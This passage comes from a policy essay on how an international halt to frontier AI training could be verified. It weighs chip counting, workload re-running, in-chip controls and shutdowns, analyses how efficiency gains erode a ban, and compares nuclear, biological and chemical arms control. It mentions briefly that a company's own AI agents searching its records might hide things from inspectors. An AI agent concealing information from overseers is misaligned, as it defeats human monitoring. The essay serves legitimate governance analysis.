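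The re-running has to happen somewhere both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. In one arrangement described by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply and operate the computers, while the inspected country controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out. The model and the data go in, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. In theory this gives inspectors strong evidence while revealing almost nothing about the model or the data.

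In practice, two runs of the same work may not match exactly even when nobody cheats, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences, and researchers haven't ruled out that someone could fake a result within that tolerance. Inspectors might also distrust the other country's chips, but to run its programs on their own, they would need the developer to convert the code. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software makes the work about 10,000 times more expensive. Re-running also confirms only that the declared work took place, so inspectors still need power or network measurements to show that the chips did nothing else.

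Engineers have begun to build these systems, though *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, describes them as a small group. One firm, Amodo, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. Another company, Lucid Computing, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100s and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is the right kind of test, but these projects cover only a few racks, far short of 20 million chips.

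### Controls inside the chip

The chip itself can provide the most direct evidence of what it was used for. Many chips already have secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved basic software. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which this software would record every job and sign the record with a key inside the chip. A related feature, confidential computing, lets a chip process data that the chip's owner can't read. An inspector could then test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions to the company. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

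Chips could also be made to stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. This would eventually disable undeclared chips, something sensors in declared data centres cannot do. However, whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's AI, so proposals usually require several parties to approve any refusal to issue one.

The main weakness is security, because a chip built for speed is hard to protect from a government that physically holds it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in similar technologies made by it and its competitor AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, so the chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the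 world now has about five times as many AI chips.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about existing features, because some leading chips already have confidential computing and governments could start using it soon. Baker and colleagues think the current versions could probably be hacked. The two views are closer than they look, because these features are useful between parties that mostly trust each other, as in the British pilot, but relying on them against a government with years to study the chips would be unwise. Both groups expect better features to take years. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a country would struggle to be sure that a foreign chip contained nothing extra.

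### Switching the chips off

If governments agreed to a halt before any of this equipment was ready, they could turn data centres off. An idle site uses little power and gives off little heat, so inspectors could use a meter to check that it is off, and satellites could help confirm this. The owner would not have to reveal any code, data or models. Inspectors would still need cameras on the chips, because someone could move them and use them elsewhere.

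In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty signed today would probably require data centres to shut down until better verification let them turn back on. A halt is possible without such verification, but people would lose much of the AI they already use, and far fewer governments would accept that. Governments could instead keep some sites running under close inspection and shut down only the ones they couldn't check.

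### Smaller runs and more reinforcement learning

All these methods become harder to use as dangerous training runs get smaller, some more than others. Reinforcement learning can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model's many attempts at each task can take up most of the computing, and producing them is the same operation as answering a customer's questions.

| Method | When it could start | Against small runs | Against reinforcement learning |
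|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | At once | Doesn't show use | Doesn't show use |
| Inspectors in laboratories | At once, if governments allow it | Good at declared sites | Good, if they can keep up |
| Power measurement | After more research | Poor | Poor |
| Limits on connections | Fairly soon | Stops groups from combining | Partial |
| Taps and re-running | After the current pilots | Moderate | Shows which model ran |
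| New features in chips | In several years | Best, if secure | Best, if secure |
| Shutdown | At once | Good | Good |

Power measurement is least reliable for small runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP within a year would need about 9% of China's chips, so inspectors could rule it out even with a 1% error across all of them. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for all but about 100 of the 1.12 million chips, an error of less than one part in 10,000. No outside sensor is likely to be that accurate. However, the unexplained computing would be scattered over many sites, and limits on connections would make it harder to combine into one run. This is a good reason to use such limits together with power measurement.

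Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that use thousands of chips for months. They think only two of the six layers, chip features and network taps, might also work for small-scale use. Either might keep a powerful model encrypted so that only monitored chips can decrypt it. Sensors are too imprecise to monitor small-scale use, and a small project involves too few people for whistleblowers to be reliable.

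Re-running a computation can show that a particular model produced a particular set of answers, but not whether those answers went to customers or will be used to train the next model. A slow connection between the chips and the outside makes such training somewhat harder to hide. The answers are only text and can be sent out easily, but the chips that produce them need regular copies of the updated model, which are large.

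It may be easier to check which model chips are running than what they are being used to do. Reinforcement learning changes a model's numbers, so they no longer match the commitment that inspectors recorded for the permitted version. Amodo wants to make it possible to verify, among other things, that chips are running a specific model that has passed certain tests. If inspectors could check this reliably, a developer who had secretly improved a model couldn't run it on any monitored chip. The developer would need unmonitored chips, and a lot of them to serve many users.

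Companies also change their models for good reasons, such as to fix a safety problem. Inspectors would have to approve each new version, which requires judgement about what the change does. People inside the laboratory are best placed to make that judgement, but they may not be able to keep up, given that Anthropic's agents took more than a billion actions in August. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could search the company's records using either the company's own AI agents or outside agents that they trust. Outside agents seem much the better choice, since the company trains its own agents and may want to hide something.

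## How long could a prohibition hold as efficiency improves?

A prohibition that depends on finding chips can last only until a dangerous training run fits into a site too small for inspectors to find. How soon that happens depends on how much computing such a run needs today, how small a site must be to escape notice, and how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed. The speed of improvement matters most, and governments might be able to change it.

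### From ten thousand chips to a hundred

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train. Running at 40% of their full speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the training would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about nine and a half months. A site of that size uses 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually find it if nobody has tried to hide it. Once training methods are a hundred times as efficient, 100 chips can do the same job in the same time, in a building that looks ordinary from outside.

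The two central estimates for recent language models are that efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year. At those rates, that hundredfold gain takes 4.2 or 2.6 years, respectively. If a ban on research slowed improvement to 20% a year, the same gain would take 25 years. In general, cutting the pace of research to a tenth makes the ban last ten times as long. The table repeats the calculation for abilities that today take a tenth as much computing, or ten times as much.

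| Efficiency gain per year | Pace, compared with threefold | Years if the ability now takes 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 163% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 3-fold | 100% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 37% | 5.7 | 11 | 17 |
| 1.2-fold | 17% | 13 | 25 | 38 |
| 1.1-fold | 9% | 24 | 48 | 72 |

Nobody knows whether dangerous abilities begin at 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less and have caused no catastrophe, which suggests that the true figure is higher. But a cheat who started from an existing model might need much less. If the 10^26 figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate of how long a ban could hold changes by about two years if efficiency triples each year, but by nearly thirteen years if it improves by 20% a year.

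The model also assumes that a new method helps a site with 100 chips as much as one with 10,000, and that the cheat learns about every new method. Both assumptions probably understate how long the ban would hold. But a cheat could let the chips run for three years instead of nine and a half months. If efficiency triples every year, that brings the date forward by 1.2 years.

Better chips also shorten the time, because the same electricity then powers more computing. If operations per watt kept rising 1.4-fold a year, the 4.2 years would become 3.2. The reduction would be much larger under a research ban, from 25 years to about nine. A ban that stopped work on algorithms but let chip design continue would therefore lose most of the time it had gained.

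### Which controls fail first

*How to Catch a GPU* calls the threshold at which a control stops working the "enforcement breaking point". It compares three tasks: monitoring chips that owners have declared, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden chips. Finding hidden chips becomes impossible first.

Monitoring declared chips doesn't get much harder as dangerous training runs shrink, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. It does get more expensive, because more people can break the rules. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to the building. Tracking new chips from the factory also works about as well for a hundred chips as for a million, but a secret factory would evade this tracking. Nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, but somebody might build one for simpler chips if those became good enough for a dangerous run. Even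 then, the factory would be larger than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to detect data centres first.

If the tracking of new chips works, inspectors have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because nobody can add to the stock afterwards. The hidden chips would also wear out. If, for illustration, half of them failed every ten years, the ban would last about three months longer if efficiency tripled every year, and 41 years instead of 25 if efficiency grew by 20% a year. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, though owners often retire them because better ones exist, not because they have broken.

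As efficiency improves, the small clusters that a ban permits become dangerous in the same way as hidden ones. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility, would now take about 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, they could do the equivalent in one year after less than six years of progress, while at 20% a year it would take 34. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, argues against fixed limits for a pause and proposes setting the threshold by how long a skilled team would need to get past it. Such a limit would tighten as methods improved, but to set it officials would have to know how good the best methods were, including any that a cheat had kept secret.

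### Do today's models already defeat the ban?

On 5 December 2026, backslashN called Anthropic's figures on the computing behind this year's Claude models "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. backslashN's main example was Plan A, which requires companies to publish their methods. Publishing is safe only if inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to use those methods dangerously. backslashN thinks the point at which unmonitored clusters become dangerous is "quite close, and maybe already here".

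Nesov replied to backslashN that how long a prohibition could hold depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need. Nesov supposes that training Fable 5.0, the model Anthropic released in June, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods have since become about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so the pause cannot last as long.

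This last conclusion seems right. Overestimating the computing that an ability requires would shorten a ban significantly, but it wouldn't make a halt pointless. The model above shows roughly how much time would be lost. If people believed that an ability took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and it really takes 10^26, the ban would last one year less at a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and about seven months less at a sixfold one. Under a research ban that held gains to 20% a year, it would last six years less.

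Plan A can tolerate hidden projects better than a fixed ceiling can in one respect, because its monitored companies keep improving their models with far more chips than any defector is likely to have. But Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a danger in the plan's publication rule. Companies may study new algorithms as long as they make them public, and the countries running the plan then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Over the years, the forbidden methods would accumulate where anyone could read them. A defector could start using all of them almost at once, and Forethought thinks a single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week. Even if that is far too fast, the computing a defector needs would fall in one large step rather than by a steady factor each year, which is the worst case for inspectors.

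### Would methods keep improving without more computing?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a halt that froze the supply of computing would also slow the search for better methods. The size of this effect is disputed.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much computing algorithmic innovation requires. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computing used in the inventors' published experiments for each one. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total computation equal to what it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the improvements. The experiments behind the transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could now do in under two hours.

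A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation to develop, because they produce the same mathematical result with fewer resources and can be tested in a few steps. Some of these still need many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many processors, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that caps on computing are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures. The count favours that conclusion in some ways, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed an idea on larger models, and it treats small and large improvements alike. Caps would also matter more in future, because the computation behind a typical new improvement has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would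 take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would presumably learn to run smaller experiments.

Research by Gundlach and colleagues on past efficiency gains gives more reason to think that a freeze would work. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gains they could account for came from the switch to the transformer and from a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more text, both of which help large training runs most. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing might slow algorithmic progress substantially. People would be unable to use improvements whose benefits appear at large scale, and they might never notice them. The earlier rule for dividing computing, from 2020, was wrong partly because its inventors had tested it on small models.

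Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known methods into those that help at any scale and those that mainly help large models, then tried some of each on small language models. The methods that help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient when combined. The others made the small models worse, so a researcher with only a few chips might well have rejected them. The researchers conclude that restricting hardware could slow progress but would not stop it.

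The transformer is a reason not to expect too much from this effect. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals in its inventors' experiments, so its advantage was clear without a giant cluster. A hidden site with 100 H100s could do 25,000 times as much computing as those experiments in nine and a half months, which is enough to benefit from many "large-scale" methods. A freeze would mostly keep people from discovering improvements that help only above that scale, which a small hidden project couldn't have used anyway.

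A formula from economics gives a rough idea of how progress would slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write A for the efficiency of methods and E for the computing that goes into experiments, and assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, so does A. When the growth of all research computing halves, so does the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can do. If E stops growing, the formula implies that methods still improve, but by a smaller factor each year. Starting from a threefold yearly pace, a hundredfold gain then takes

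(100^β − 1) / (1.1 × β) years

This comes to about 8 years if β is 0.25, 16 years if it is 0.5 and 90 years if it is 1. The formula cannot predict how long a freeze would hold, because the result is very sensitive to β and nobody knows β well. But it gives a reason to expect longer than the 4.2 years of the simple model.

The formula also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of computing, but not of labour, holds research back. They acknowledge that this rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI improves its own software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, however, argues that the first AI systems able to do all the work of AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without any more chips. Limits on experiments and the length of training runs would slow this progress, but more efficient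 methods would reduce the computing needed for both.

A freeze on computing that began before full automation might therefore extend four years to something like eight or sixteen. That is a guess, and one new method as important as the transformer could invalidate it. A freeze that began after full automation might add very little time.

### Why MIRI would ban the research

Both estimates fall far short of the several decades that MIRI wants, so its plan also restricts research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives three reasons for this restriction.

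- Steady progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to watch by a factor of three every year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous.
- Progress sometimes comes in jumps, with little warning.
- Some other approach to AI, not based on today's neural networks, might succeed with far fewer chips, and the agreement "would not be robust" to that.

MIRI may be understating the danger of sudden jumps in efficiency. Its draft cites an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the figure at about 77 for the largest models of 2017. A jump of that size would use up nearly all of the hundredfold margin between 10,000 chips and 100 at once, whereas steady progress would give governments a few years to see that the margin is running out.

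The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on methods for training outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make such chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research.

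Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations, and gave people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present, and keep track of where they work. They could also place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows would provide another check, because an unfamiliar method in their code would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

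### How many people would have to stop?

MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It started from the 2,708 people whom six developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, listed as contributors in papers on their models. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, MIRI estimates in its draft that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing for a frontier model.

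The numbers are much larger outside that group. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI. *Why a research ban?* guesses that a law against publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. If so, about five of the 5,000 researchers at the top companies would carry on, as would 10,000 out of ten million people with basic knowledge, though few of the latter could achieve much.

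A ban only has to slow research, not stop everyone from doing it. To last 25 years in the model, it must cut the pace to about a sixth of the threefold rate. Greenblatt's formula, which relates progress to researchers and computing, suggests that this is possible. If nine tenths of the researchers left and the rest had a tenth of the computing, the pace would fall to a tenth and the ban would last about 42 years. This is probably too optimistic, because Barnett's figures show that many useful ideas have needed very few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

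A secret government project is a more serious problem than stubborn individuals. Its members would believe that they were obeying the law and serving their country, so the threat of prison would not deter them, and their government could choose people unlikely to talk. According to the draft, intelligence agencies would probably notice a large effort, but one aimed at a different kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". As AI agents take over more of the research, the ban would also have to restrict what people ask existing models to do.

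### The cost to science

Unlike rules about chips, which restrict how people use certain machines, a research ban restricts what people may find out and tell each other. MIRI itself calls this "controversial and normally a bad idea". The boundary between banned and permitted research would be hard to draw, because someone who finds a faster way to multiply large grids of numbers to improve weather forecasts could also make AI cheaper to train. Under the draft, officials could move the boundary whenever conditions changed, so researchers might avoid whole subjects to be safe.

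The legal position is also unclear, at least in the United States. Since 1946 American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech. They had a chance in 1979, when a magazine planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

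A research ban could also harm AI safety. Studying how models learn can help make them safer, but it can also suggest cheaper ways to train them, so a cautious official might forbid such research altogether. If the details of new methods were secret, outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the danger still justified the ban.

These are heavy burdens for a measure that might last a generation. Governments could reduce them by first restricting funding and publication, as the draft suggests, since most researchers want a legal job and recognition for their work. Without salaries, large experiments or journals, the field would probably slow greatly even if governments left private conversation alone. Neither these restrictions nor interrogating professors would stop a secret state project.

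### Changing the computers

MIRI equates one H100 with three to ten ordinary PCs, so 10,000 H100s equal 30,000 to 100,000 PCs. If efficiency triples every year, a single PC could do the work of all 10,000 H100s after nine or ten years. It would take about six years with a sixfold yearly gain and about sixty with a 20% gain. The computing needed might well stop falling before then, because a PC can do at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in nine and a half months, which is less than the lowest estimate of what a human brain does in 32 years.

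If the fall continues, a government that had gained several decades could use them to restrict what home computers can do. Phones and games consoles already run only software with a digital signature that the manufacturer accepts. Chip makers could build a similar check into every processor fast enough to be useful for training. These processors would run games and spreadsheets as usual but block unapproved training programs, so nobody would have to monitor what people did with their computers.

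The old machines would have to wear out first. If home computers became dangerous in ten years, many of the old ones would still work, but if that took sixty years, hardly any would. So the plan is realistic only if something else, such as a research ban, has already slowed progress.

It would also give whoever approves the software a great deal of power over computing in general. Film studios and scientists would need permission for their programs, because they use much the same arithmetic as AI developers. People have often broken the locks on phones and consoles, and one broken lock would matter far more here. Governments could limit the rule to the fastest chips and leave ordinary processors open, which would preserve most of the freedom people have now. But that would be safe only as long as nobody found a way to train a dangerous model on an ordinary processor.

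## Have bans on other technologies held?

Controls on home computers would matter only once AI training had become small enough to hide. Uranium enrichment, one of the two ways to obtain the explosive material for a nuclear bomb, has already become small enough to hide, and the ban on new nuclear powers has so far survived the change. Bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and the genetic editing of babies have had very different results. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concedes that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but argues that superintelligence is dangerous enough to be an exception.

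### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons while they work towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build such weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for help with nuclear power. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations against what they find. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

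In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke and nine have them now, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. North Korea is the only member that has left, three years before its first nuclear test. No country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections.

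Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then hid nuclear work. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test when the 1991 Gulf War exposed its programme. Inspectors had missed it because they mainly checked what Iraq declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began looking for undeclared sites as well, and 133 countries have accepted a protocol that gives it wider access. The agency still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

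The Non-Proliferation Treaty may get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway, since a government that doesn't want a bomb has little reason not to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to separate the treaty's effect from that restraint. The best attempt, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compares members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. They estimate that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year is 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. Over ten years, that would be about 50% and 11%. But governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so no statistical model can fully adjust for them, and only 6 of 13 studies found that members were clearly less likely to seek or build the bomb. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say by how much.

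### How enrichment became easy to hide

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and weapons use at least 90%. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier, so a plant has to sort the two by weight in many stages. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4%, so reaching weapons grade takes well over a thousand stages. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier kind collects at the wall. Each centrifuge stage raises the ratio by 20 to 50%. Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that thirty or forty of these stages are enough.

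Fewer stages need much less electricity. Diffusion uses about fifty times as much as centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The 1960 figures in the table come from a secret study by Union Carbide, an American government contractor. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, published the study after it was declassified.

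| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per unit of enrichment | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Power per square metre of plant | 10,000 W | 160 W |
| Power for a plant, as estimated in 1960 | Hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands | 4 MW for a small secret one |

The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that by the 1960s a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Such a building gives off about as much heat per square metre as a restaurant, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. It leaks so little gas that inspectors have to be within a few kilometres to detect it, so they must already know roughly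 where it is.

The electricity needed to enrich uranium fell fiftyfold over about two decades. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year, it will fall fiftyfold in 3.6 years, or in 2.2 years if it falls sixfold a year. Enrichment has also had only one such fall. All of today's plants use centrifuges, and nothing much better has replaced them, whereas AI researchers may keep finding savings for a long time. Governments had decades to adapt to the centrifuge, but under a halt on AI they might have only a few years to adapt to cheaper training.

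American officials tried something like a research ban on centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for bombs. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission wanted West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, which was commercial and open. The State Department expected the Germans to resist, because sudden secrecy might make their neighbours suspect a bomb programme. Meanwhile, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people built a working set of linked centrifuges within 15 months. A 1964 study estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a secret plant by itself, or five if it knew something about the American work.

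By that estimate, secrecy caused a three-year delay. The secrecy ended when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for the European enrichment company Urenco, copied the company's designs in the 1970s. Pakistan used them to make its first bomb, and Khan later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. A ban on AI research would have the same weakness, because even if it kept a method from most people for years, one person with access could then leak it.

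Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. According to MIT News, Kemp also found that today's controls would not have stopped past programmes. If that is right, there are only nine nuclear powers mainly because most governments don't want the bomb, or fear what would happen if they were caught making one. Kemp therefore thinks policy should concentrate on motives. This is partly good news for a halt on AI, because it shows that a ban can survive for decades after inspectors lose the ability to find small sites, but only if few governments want to break it.

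### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan

Iran received its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and worked in secret for 15 years. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that the government had built undeclared nuclear sites, and Iran confirmed the following February that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had spent several years building another plant near Qom, now known as Fordow (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). American officials believed it would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, enough to produce material for one bomb a year, according to Ploughshares' *Obama: "Iran is Breaking Rules that All Nations Must Follow"*.

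Exiles exposed Natanz, and three governments brought the evidence on Fordow to the agency, so neither discovery began with a routine inspection. The inspectors helped afterwards by finding undeclared experiments and traces of highly enriched uranium. The two discoveries support the view that a search for hidden data centres would depend heavily on informants and spies.

In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on its nuclear program and much closer monitoring. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran kept to them until July 2019, more than a year after President Trump took the United States out of the agreement. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of arms-control agreements, counts the Iran agreement among the effective ones. It was effective while both sides kept to it, and its collapse had nothing to do with the quality of the monitoring.

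Inspectors know much less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before Israel began bombing it in June 2025. On 12 June Iran declared a further enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, writes that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating, but that inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. A government that bombed a data centre to enforce a halt might likewise lose track of any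 chips and model copies that had left the building.

Even so, Iran has no known nuclear weapon almost forty years after it received the designs. Inspections, sanctions, sabotage and bombing all contributed, along with Iran's own hesitation, but no one can say how much each mattered.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on arms control and AI, cites an explanation by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe of why biological weapons are harder to check for than missiles. Missile silos are large, stay in place and have no other use, so another country can count them from space. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and an inspector who enters a plant to check may also learn a company's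 commercial secrets. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention but failed, partly because of disputes over those secrets and over research on defence against biological attack.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. By common estimates, 60,000 people worked on the programme at its height, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The first detailed inside account came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

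This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. If 60,000 people kept the secret for 15 years before one of them gave a full account, each person had about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The true chance was somewhat higher, because the programme started smaller. At the one-in-a-million rate, a secret AI project with 1,254 contributors, the number Google named for Gemini, would have a 99% chance of lasting ten years without such a defector.

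The Soviet state controlled its borders and told most of the staff little, and few governments today could isolate their AI researchers so completely. Rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. But the programme that paid them operates under American law, and an employee of a secret state laboratory would first have to get out of the country.

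UN inspectors uncovered a smaller programme, in Iraq, by tracking materials. After the Gulf War, they found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq had no good explanation and in 1995 admitted making biological weapons. The inspectors had unusual powers because Iraq had lost the war, but their method was ordinary accounting, much like the proposed counts of AI chips.

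The Biological Weapons Convention made such weapons disreputable, and no government now openly claims to have any. But it didn't stop the Soviet Union from running the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Because the convention didn't provide for inspections, nobody could show them otherwise.

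### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a system for verifying compliance, which the biological convention lacks. Members must declare their weapons and the factories that made them, and destroy both while inspectors watch. Inspectors also make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants that handle certain substances. A member can demand a surprise inspection of another country, but none has done so.

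Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023, when the United States finished its share. This took 26 years, more than twice as long as planned. No other treaty has eliminated as much of an entire class of weapons under inspection.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention held weapons back. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 its air force used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun. After the Syrian government fell in 2024, inspectors learned of more than 100 sites that might have been part of its chemical weapons programme. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and the following year its agents poisoned a former spy in England with the nerve agent Novichok. Investigators could identify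 the chemicals only after the attacks, from blood and soil samples.

The treaty was therefore very good at removing large stocks and poor at finding small ones. That is a reasonable result for chemical weapons, since a few hidden kilograms can kill people but can't win a war. A ban on advanced AI with the same record would be disastrous if a small hidden project could produce a superintelligence.

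### Edited and cloned babies

No global treaty forbids creating a child with edited genes, but more than 70 countries prohibit it and most scientists think it is too early to try. Nobody inspects fertility clinics for gene editing, and a search would be hopeless because the equipment fits in an ordinary laboratory.

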